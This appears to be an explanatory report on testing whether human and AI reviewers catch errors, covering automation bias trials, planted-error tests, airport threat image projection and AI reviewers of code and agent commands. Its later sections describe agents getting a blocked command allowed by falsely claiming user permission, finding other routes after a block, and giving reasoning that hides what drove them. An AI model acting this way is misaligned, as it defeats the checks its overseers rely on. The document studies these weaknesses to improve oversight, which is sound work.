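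A small effect also has several explanations. The Dane County judge mostly made her own decisions, and they were more accurate than the score. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also resisted advice, but doing so usually cost them money. In a workplace, a reviewer may ignore the software because she finds it annoying, or because she rejects everyone.

An average can also hide large differences between reviewers. If an office's ten reviewers give way in 40% of conflicts on average, each might do so 40% of the time, or four might always give way while six never do. An applicant whose file goes to one of those four gets no real human review. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that researchers largely blame the disappointing results of pretrial risk tools on how much judges differ in following them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In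 Mind* reassigns Dane County cases to simulated judges who respond differently to the score and measures how the estimated average effect changes.

Varying the recommendation separately for each reviewer would remedy this, but it takes many cases. For a reviewer who approves about half of her applications, measuring her response to within 10 percentage points either way takes roughly 190 cases with each recommendation, or about 380 in total. A busy loan officer might get through that many in a week. A manager who handles a dozen dismissals a year would need more than 30 years.

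### Altering real cases and replaying closed ones

In any experiment on live cases, some people may get a different decision than they would have otherwise. In Dane County, half of the eligible defendants went without a score for two and a half years. When the experiment ended, the county announced that it would print scores for eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). Withholding scores is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether they help, and the interim results suggest that the defendants without one were not much worse off.

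Deliberately giving a reviewer false advice is much harder to defend. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that a randomised trial of wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline would be unethical. Lowering a score could leave a child in danger. A lender could show a loan officer the true recommendation after she records her decision and let her reconsider before the customer hears it. This would protect customers, but officers who discovered the deception would probably start checking recommendations more carefully than usual.

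Replaying closed files avoids these risks. The organisation takes cases it has already settled, removes the outcome and the original recommendation, and attaches a new recommendation chosen at random. Reviewers who have not seen the files then decide them as if they were new. The lender could run its three-group experiment this way without refusing anyone a loan.

Removing the original recommendation can be difficult because it may have shaped the rest of the file. If a caseworker saw a high score and asked the family more questions, her notes will contain more worrying details than they would have otherwise. A reviewer who reads those notes when the case is replayed with the opposite recommendation may still reach the original outcome. The reviewer would then look independent, even though she was following the old score through its effect on the notes.

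Replays work best when the original reviewer also worked from documents. In the Utah trial, judges decided without a hearing, from the charges, a police officer's sworn statement, any criminal records they looked up online and, in some cases, the score. The researchers obtained these materials, so they could give another judge almost exactly what the first one saw. In Dane County, lawyers sometimes told the judge about a defendant's job or family, so a replay there would miss anything nobody wrote down.

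The reviewers will also usually know that their answers won't affect real cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that hotline staff might treat hypothetical calls differently from real allegations of child abuse. Reviewers who know that researchers are watching may also read pages that they might skip with 300 real cases waiting.

An organisation can partly check whether reviewers are more sceptical in the replay than in their daily work by leaving the original recommendation on some of the replayed files. If reviewers override 4% of recommendations in their daily work but 15% of the unaltered ones in the replay, the replay will probably underestimate how much the recommender controls their real decisions.

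## Tests that plant known errors

Two loan officers may each defer to the software in 40% of their disagreements with it, one mostly when it is right and the other mostly when it is wrong. An experiment that reverses recommendations at random can show the same causal effect on both officers' decisions. To tell the officers apart, a tester can add recommendations she knows to be wrong to their cases and count how many each officer rejects. This planted-error test measures whether a reviewer who is free to disagree does so when a recommendation is wrong.

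### Running the test

A lender testing its loan officers would first need errors like the ones its software makes. Appeals and complaints are a good source. They might show that the software counted a debt the applicant had already repaid, or merged the records of two people with the same name. The officer must also be able to discover the error. If she accepts a recommendation that nothing she can check contradicts, the lender learns that the file has a gap but learns little about her.

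The tester then mixes the wrong recommendations with sound ones. An officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error, and only her rejection of the sound cases would show that she wasn't telling them apart. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes matched controls of this kind for testing whoever checks AI-written software. Someone has to confirm that the sound cases are sound, or a careful officer will lose marks for finding a genuine mistake.

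Officers can know that the lender runs tests, but they should not know which files are planted. Planted files therefore need ordinary case numbers and dates, and the person who assigns files should not know which ones are planted either. Ghanem also advises keeping the test cases confidential and replacing them regularly, since anyone who learns what they are can prepare for them.

Planted cases should not affect customers, so the lender can use closed files, as in a replay, and block any letter the officer's decision would normally trigger.

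### Scoring both kinds of case

Rejecting a wrong recommendation is a hit, and rejecting a sound one is a false alarm. Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% gives 0, 80% gives about 0.84, and 10% gives about −1.28.

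Reviewer A rejects 80 of 100 wrong recommendations and 10 of 100 sound ones, so her d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. Reviewer B rejects 20 of the 100 in each group, so her d′ is 0. B does no better than if she rejected 20% of recommendations at random, though her 20% override rate might look healthy in a log.

A's score has a margin of error of roughly ±0.4 with 100 cases of each kind, and about ±1 with 20 of each.

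A high d′ does not guarantee that a reviewer improves the results. Suppose the software errs in 50 of 1,000 yes/no cases and every rejection reverses the outcome. Reviewer C, in the last row, can tell wrong recommendations from sound ones as well as A can, but she needs stronger evidence before she rejects one.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations rejected | Sound recommendations rejected | d′ | Errors left in 1,000 cases |
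|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 50 |
| A | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 105 |
| B | 20% | 20% | 0 | 230 |
| C | 42% | 1% | 2.1 | about 39 |

A corrects 40 errors but spoils 95 sound results, because sound cases are much more common. The lender could still benefit from her reviews by treating each rejection as a request for a second look. A colleague would then closely examine 135 files instead of 1,000.

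### Physicians and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) reports a trial that tested whether physicians would notice an AI system breaking down. The researchers asked 48 physicians, counting 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The participants first read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its recommendations by hand so that it was right about nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

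The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians rejected 58% of the recommendations and accepted 42%. The block has no false-alarm rate because it contained no sound recommendations, so d′ can't be calculated for it.

Half the physicians had to classify each sound themselves before seeing the AI's answer. Their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly from block to block, so harder sounds do not explain the decline. In the last three blocks, the physicians did better than the AI alone would have, but worse than they did without it.

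Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should beat the AI alone, or they should at least do no worse than the person alone. The physicians failed the first standard when the AI was good, scoring 81% while the AI alone scored 90%. When the AI was bad, they failed the second by doing worse than physicians working without it.

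Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer did not help either. In the last block, physicians who did this were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, the margin of error on this 13-point gap is about 14 points, so the result is good evidence against a large benefit but weak evidence that judging first does harm.

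The physicians' confidence in their own first classifications fell sooner than their trust in the AI, which may explain the result. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure encouraged the physicians to doubt themselves first.

Real malfunctions are often subtler than a drop to zero, and a physician on a ward can examine the patient. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the results. The mismatched pictures may also have confused people in the last block. Having students among the participants probably does not explain the findings, since the results were the same after the researchers adjusted for experience.

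### Whether experience protects a reviewer

In an older experiment, the radiologists' experience made a large difference. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast-imaging findings. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

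| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced group, with more than 15 years' experience on average, still got fewer than half of these cases right.

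The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists combines the help they got from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, because they had a suggestion for every mammogram. It therefore doesn't show how much a wrong suggestion alone hurt them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. Its suggestions were wrong 30% of the time in the main set, and a hospital would probably stop using a product that was wrong that often.

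*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a cleaner comparison, in which nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some scans carried a false AI finding. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. The sample is small, but this is the best evidence here that expertise can protect a reviewer completely on some tasks.

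The damage from wrong advice can also be modest. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists classified 24 cases, first alone and then with AI advice. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 3 points and incorrect advice lowered it by 7. With results this varied, it is risky to assume that a detection rate from one job holds in another.

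### False threats in real baggage

Airports have long planted errors in routine work. Their X-ray machines insert stored images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags, a method called threat image projection. If the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows her whether it was planted. She then examines the bag again without the false image, so the test does not hide a real weapon or delay the passenger much.

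No software recommends an outcome to the screener in this set-up. The test therefore measures whether she searches properly, which a good reviewer must also do, but not whether she is willing to overrule anyone.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted images were also more likely to catch the auditors, with the odds rising by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in planted-image score.

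Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the planted images. So a screener who scores 90% on planted images does not necessarily find 90% of real weapons, though the score is useful for comparing her with her colleagues.

The airport's system recorded no usable false-alarm rate because it kept only a total of the ordinary bags that screeners rejected, and many of those contained another prohibited item, such as a large bottle of liquid. Without that rate, Buser and colleagues could not calculate sensitivity, and a screener who stopped every bag would have had a perfect score.

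They could calculate how many planted images a fair assessment needs. Reliability, in this context, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners and not from chance. If a test has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts its reliability when it becomes k times as long:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises its reliability to 1.4/1.7, or about 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when the result has consequences for the person tested, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching that level took an average of 214 planted images per screener. The airport planted a false threat in 2.9% of images, so a screener had to inspect about 7,400 bags to see that many.

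The number needed rose over the four years because most screeners came to score near the maximum, which left little difference between them to measure. They may have improved or just learned to recognise the images. Each library held about 1,000 images, the airport replaced at least 10% of them a year, and the average screener saw 345 planted images every six months.

### The case against relying on human oversight

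Article 14 of the EU AI Act and many similar policies depend on reviewers noticing when a system is wrong. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He concludes that the policies make matters worse, because they give agencies false confidence to adopt flawed algorithms and a way to avoid accountability for the harm. He accepts that human oversight might be a reasonable compromise if it worked, so his argument depends heavily on the evidence that it doesn't work.

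The trials support a weaker claim than "cannot". The physicians rejected more than half of the wrong recommendations even in the worst block, and the most experienced aneurysm readers were unaffected by false findings. But an agency that has not measured its own reviewers has little basis for telling the public that those reviewers make a system safe. Green's claim about cover is harder to test. Reader studies do not show whether agencies buy worse software because they plan to have someone check it. Testing that would require studying how agencies choose their systems.

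In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint about the phrase "human in the loop", comparing its use to greenwashing, in which a company makes itself sound kinder to the environment than it is. When a person controls a robot remotely, there is a real loop because information travels to the operator and instructions travel back. But keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means keeping her informed. Wilson and colleagues argue that the phrase blurs this difference, so a supplier can suggest that a person controls a decision when she may only hear about it. They urge readers to ask what effect the human has and whether anyone has evidence of it.

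A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The losses were in decision tasks. Combining the two tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than the people and improve it when the people were better.

This is a serious problem for anyone who promises that adding a reviewer will improve a good system. Still, a human-AI pair that does worse than its better member can do better than the person alone. Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally, while a hospital might accept a few more trivial errors from a reviewer who stops a rare fatal one.

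### Whether time, training and design can help

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, agrees with much of this criticism but thinks agencies can change the conditions that cause the problem. He reports that in his own research, people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors when the guidance became wrong. He recommends realistic workloads, training in how people make decisions, and tests of whether users still detect failures after long exposure to a system. His article gives no detection rates, so evidence for each remedy has to come from other sources.

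The evidence on how time affects reviewers is fairly good. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of planted airport images in which detection began to fall after ten minutes under a high workload, and fell faster as the shift went on. Shorter turns at the screen would be sensible. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred approaches such as focusing on borderline marks, though the workshops did not establish whether that catches more errors.

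The evidence for training is weaker. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports on 20 physicians in Japan, half of whom practised judging when to trust a diagnostic AI. The trained physicians got 41.5% of diagnoses right, compared with 46% for the others. The difference could be due to chance, but the margin of error includes a benefit from training of at most about 4 points.

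Ghanem cites earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on AI when they had to form a judgment first, but this did not help the physicians classifying heart sounds.

Planting errors may itself improve detection. People tend to miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the screens contained one. Adding screens with a T, and showing the students afterwards where it was, helped them find more of the Ts that hadn't been planted without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two targets, T and O, detection improved mainly for the letter the researchers had planted more often. An office that planted only wrong incomes might therefore help its reviewers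 spot wrong incomes but do little to help them spot merged records.

### Proposed indicators for human review

Ghanem proposes several indicators that an organisation could record about its reviewers:

- the share of planted errors they catch without the machine's help
- the share they catch in normal work, followed over time
- their override rate compared with the machine's measured error rate
- their median review time compared with the time available
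- how often they record a judgment before seeing the machine's answer, and how often the two differ

The rates at which a reviewer catches planted errors with and without seeing the recommendation are most useful together. A loan officer who catches 80% of errors unaided but 40% when she can see the recommendation has the skill to find them and is deferring to it. If she catches 40% either way, she needs training or better files.

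A reviewer may never have overridden a machine because its errors are rare. If the machine errs once in 1,000 cases and a reviewer has seen 200, there is an 82% chance that she has not yet had an error to reject. When errors are rare, it is therefore too strong to argue, as Ghanem does, that someone who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing.

Ghanem also predicts that when there are too many cases to read, carefully checking a sample will catch more errors than approving every case, but has not tested this. In 250 minutes, an officer can give 1,000 files 15 seconds each or 50 files five minutes each. If 50 of the 1,000 files are wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain only two or three of them. Sampling would therefore help mainly by revealing a pattern that the lender could fix in all its files, and it probably wouldn't protect an applicant whose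 file had an unusual error.

Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, recommends that executives also use the results of planted-error tests to set thresholds at which the machine must hand the decision to a person.

### Unrealistic errors and rare ones

Reviewers can learn to recognise a planted case without getting better at finding real errors. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag. The UK Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists a library of fictional threats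 approved for screening equipment, but a realistic picture of a gun can still be inserted where a gun would be implausible.

A tester also can't plant kinds of error she doesn't know about. Before anyone discovered that the warehouse's attendance software was counting protected leave, nobody would have thought to plant that mistake, so a reviewer could have passed every test and still signed those dismissals.

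Tests also take longer when errors are rare. A tester who plants one error in every 50 files needs 5,000 files to collect 100 errors. Planting errors in half the files would shorten the test, but reviewers may become more suspicious when they keep finding mistakes. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a test in which radiologists read a set of mammograms with far more cancers than usual. Even without AI, they caught markedly more cancers and raised markedly more false alarms than the original screening had.

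A short test at a realistic error rate is not very reassuring either. A reviewer who catches 20 out of 20 planted errors could still miss about one in seven errors in real cases. For a manager who handles a dozen dismissals a year, even 20 planted errors would outnumber her real cases. Her employer could pool results from many managers to learn how well they perform as a group, but an employee whose dismissal she signed would still not know whether she catches mistakes.

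## When the reviewer is an AI system

In most of these tests, software proposed an outcome and a person checked it. AI systems now also do much of the checking, sometimes of another AI system's work.

In one arrangement, an AI reviewer examines the work and a person signs off on it. For example, an AI system comments on a programmer's pull request (a proposed code change), and a colleague reads the comments and decides whether to merge the change. In the other arrangement, the AI reviewer's verdict takes effect automatically. For example, when an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps) tries to delete some files, a second AI system blocks the deletion or lets it run.

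An organisation can say that a colleague makes the decision when in practice the AI reviewer does, if the colleague approves every change it recommends without checking. The lawsuit against Workday depends partly on whether employers' staff or Workday's software made the decisions.

### Changing the verdict or the explanation

When a person signs off on code that an AI has reviewed, a tester can measure the AI's influence by having developers review closed pull requests with randomly chosen AI verdicts attached. But AI reviewers usually give reasons, which complicates the test. A reversed verdict needs a false reason, and a developer who looks for the supposed fault won't find it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of surveyed developers said they check whether AI comments on a pull request are valid. But a developer who checks every comment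 can still miss a fault the AI didn't mention if she looks only where the comments point. A tester should also delete some correct comments and count how often developers find the faults they described.

When an AI reviewer's verdict takes effect automatically, reversing it reveals little, because the verdict controls the action by design. A more useful test is whether the reviewer defers to whoever produced the work. The tester can keep an agent's deletion command the same and change only the agent's explanation, for instance by adding a claim that the user has already approved the deletion. If the verdict then changes from "block" to "allow", the agent can get a blocked command allowed by claiming to have permission.

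Anthropic tried to prevent this in "auto mode", a setting in its coding agent, Claude Code, where an AI reviewer, instead of the user, decides whether to allow risky commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's commentary or the results of its earlier commands. Including that material made the reviewer worse at catching risky actions. Without it, though, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up a job's number or made it up.

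A block also doesn't always decide the outcome. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually looks for another approach, so a tester has to check whether the agent eventually does the same damage with a command the reviewer allows.

### Repeated runs, complete logs and new versions

An AI reviewer can decide the same case hundreds of times from the same starting point, whereas a person would remember having decided it before. A tester can therefore measure the effect of an explanation in a single case, which is impossible with a human reviewer. Measuring an effect to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 380 decisions, which can all be made on the same case. The result applies only to that case, so the tester still needs a varied set of cases.

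Logs can also show at which stage an AI reviewer dropped an error it had already found. A human referee who did the same would leave no such record. At AAAI-26, a large AI research conference, an AI system reviewed papers in stages, and its designers saved the output of each stage. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) tested the system on published papers into which they had inserted errors. The stage that assessed a paper's significance caught 53% of the inserted errors about significance, but the final review mentioned only 45%.

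The reasons in a log are less reliable. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent can produce reasoning that does not reflect what drove its actions. People do this too, but a stated reason is easier to test when the reviewer is an AI system. If the AI rejects a pull request and gives a missing test as the reason, the tester can add the test and run the review again. If the AI rejects the change again but gives a different reason, the missing test was probably not the real reason for the first rejection.

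Test results can go out of date overnight if a supplier replaces the model. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's auto mode with synthetic examples of dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, on attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. An organisation that relies on an AI reviewer should therefore keep a private set of planted errors and retest the reviewer on it after every update.

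Small changes in wording can matter as well. Auto mode's reviewer is first told to give a quick yes-or-no answer and to err on the side of blocking. If it flags a command, it rereads the same material and is told to reason carefully. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a set of real risky ones. Both stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% and missed 17%. The instruction and the use of reasoning changed together, so we can't tell from these figures how much the wording alone contributed.

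Ghanem cites a cleaner example, in which GPT-4 reversed its verdict on whether code was secure in roughly one case in six after trivial renaming within the code. GPT-4 is an old model and current ones may be more consistent, but anyone can repeat the test by renaming a few variables.

### Errors that the producer and the reviewer share

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 code changes and makes a mistake in 100 of them. If a reviewer misses 10% of mistakes, and its blind spots are unrelated to those of the system that wrote the code, 10 mistakes get through, or 1% of all changes. If the reviewer has exactly the same blind spots as that system, all 100 get through, or 10% of all changes.

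Most real pairs probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Ghanem gives a formula for the share of cases in which an error gets through:

average of b × average of t + Cov(b, t)

Here b is the chance that the producer makes an error in a given case, and t is the chance that the reviewer would miss an error in that case. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when the two tend to be high in the same cases. In this example, a tenth of the changes are hard for both:

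| Changes | Number | Producer errs | Reviewer misses an error | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 5% | 5% | 2.25 |
| Hard | 100 | 55% | 55% | 30.25 |
| All | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 32.5 |

More than three times as many errors get through as the simple multiplication predicts. The example also shows that planted-error tests can underestimate how often a reviewer misses real errors. If a tester spread planted errors evenly over all 1,000 changes, the reviewer would miss 10% of them, but it misses 32.5% of the errors the producer makes. Ghanem proposes dividing the miss rate for the producer's errors by the miss rate for planted errors. A ratio of 1 means that the producer and reviewer fail independently, and here the ratio is 3.25.

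Anthropic's figures allow a rough version of this comparison. Auto mode's reviewer, itself a Claude model, missed 17% of the risky actions that Claude had actually attempted, but only 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data, a ratio of about 3. This is weak evidence of shared blind spots because the two sets contained different kinds of action and the first had only 52 examples. The misses Anthropic examined are more suggestive. In most of them, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission, and the agent had probably made the same mistake. However, a person might also misread an instruction as vague as "clean up the PR".

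Different AI models often make the same mistakes on exam-style questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of many pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions they both missed, although they had no publicly known link. More accurate models also tended to agree more on their errors, so a better reviewer may not be a more independent one.

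Asking several models to vote helps less when they make the same mistakes. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right in 99.6% of cases. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right only 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote rejected an available correct answer on about 14% of them.

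Answering an exam question is different from looking for a fault in someone else's work, and a model might notice an error when reviewing that it would have made when producing the work itself. Ghanem mentions two more relevant preprints from 2026, in which coding agents that wrote separate versions of the same program often failed in the same places. But he acknowledges that nobody has directly measured whether AI systems that write, defend and attack software all fail together.

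A model may also be biased towards its own work. Ghanem cites Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models used as evaluators recognised and favoured their own text. Hiding the author's name may not help if the model can recognise its own style. A tester could plant the same fault in code from the reviewer's own model and in code from another model, and compare how often the reviewer misses it.

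Using a different company's model as the reviewer may help, but the two models have probably learned from much of the same public text. Ordinary software that runs the code and checks the results is less likely to share a language model's blind spots, though it catches only the kinds of fault someone designed it to find.

### Approving an agent's commands

People could also provide independent judgment, but they approve most of what agents ask to do. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

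The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they are clearly willing to disagree with it. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and few have a preference about a routine command.

Anthropic provides better evidence from a planted-error test with 1,053 paid testers who were working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. They then gave the same commands to auto mode's reviewer. Anthropic's totals imply these results:

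| | AI blocked the command | AI allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the AI caught 89%. A second check by these testers would have added very little, since they caught only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the AI allowed. That is well below their overall rate, which suggests that some commands looked harmless to both the testers and the AI.

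Anthropic sells Claude Code and had a reason to want this result. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. The announcement doesn't include how often they rejected harmless commands. Still, the gap is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it. For routine commands, a typical user's click seems to provide little protection.

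Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved commands manually may have done so because their work was riskier.

Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans. Anthropic has therefore moved many users from approving commands themselves to letting an AI reviewer decide without their approval. Users go back to approving commands if the reviewer blocks three in a row or 20 in a session.

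### Code review when output outgrows the reviewers

A similar shift took place at a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target after ten months, by which time AI tools had written about 90% of its pull requests.

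The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The company filled the gap mostly with AI review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

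Human review work increased even though the percentage of pull requests with a written human comment fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later, so the number with a written human comment rose from roughly 39 to 65. The number that no human reviewed rose much faster, from about 11 to 99.

The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but many probably became quicker, since people had about twice as many pull requests to review. The records don't show whether reviewers were following the AI's comments. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically after an AI review, and the AI plainly decided the outcome of those.

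He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Programmers who had merged an AI-written change were more likely to open a bug fix soon afterwards, but also more likely to open a new feature, by about the same amount, so they seem to have been busier in general.

This is reassuring about obvious faults, but the data do not cover security holes, outages or code that becomes harder to maintain. The company may also have let safer changes bypass human review. It could find out what its human reviewers still contribute by having a person review a random sample of the changes it would have approved automatically, and counting the faults that person finds.

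### AI comments on conference papers

Academic conferences have used AI reviewers more cautiously, without letting them recommend an outcome. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at ICLR 2025, another large AI conference, in which an AI system commented on the referees' reviews. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the submission had already answered and unprofessional remarks. Only the referee and the programme chairs could see its feedback, and the referee was free to ignore it.

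The researchers assigned papers at random to have none, half or all of their reviews selected for feedback. Referees updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 heavily revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time.

The feedback had much less effect on which papers the conference accepted. It accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others. With about 7,700 papers in the first group and 3,850 in the second, this 1.5-point difference has a margin of error of nearly 2 points, so the feedback may have had no effect or may have raised acceptance by about 3 points. Thakkar and colleagues designed the system to help referees explain their opinions better, so a large effect on acceptance would have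 been surprising.

AAAI-26 gave each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review a complete AI review, labelled as such, alongside at least two human reviews. The AI review contained no score or recommendation. Of the committee members who answered a survey, 13.8% said the AI review changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it did not.

This figure is only a rough guide to the AI's influence. People who felt strongly may have been more likely to answer, and a referee may not know what changed her mind. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no group without one for comparison. A future conference could withhold the AI review from a random half of its papers and compare the decisions, as ICLR did with its feedback.

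Biswas and colleagues also tested the system's reviews on 783 planted errors. It caught 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt to a language model. But a language model had written the errors, and another judged whether the reviews had caught them. If all the models involved tend to overlook the same kind of flaw, the test would probably miss it too. Human referees seem to notice different things. In the survey, 46.6% of committee members said the AI had raised concerns that a person would have struggled to catch, while 49.4% said it had overlooked points that a person would probably have caught.

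### Tired approvers and scarce attention

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents, as companies now design them, makes people worse at oversight, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more text and requests than its user can follow, so she starts approving requests without reading them. Because the agent does the work, she also gets less practice at it and gradually loses the skill she needs to notice a mistake.

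They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer treats users' approval as evidence that an agent did well and trains on it, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users would then approve even faster, and the next round of training would reinforce that style.

The evidence for the first step is fairly good. In Anthropic's test, people rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is less direct, since it comes partly from users' own accounts and from research on other kinds of automation. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, which a developer could test by checking whether an agent's summaries become shorter and more confident as its users tire.

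One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. This explains why adapting may be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Claude Code users already treat plans very differently from single commands, so better-designed approval requests might help a great deal.

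Several of their proposals follow that idea. An agent could present a finished unit of work as a whole, so that the user makes one considered decision instead of 40 quick ones. The user could record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, although this did not help the physicians who classified heart sounds. Employers could plant errors and give reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff.

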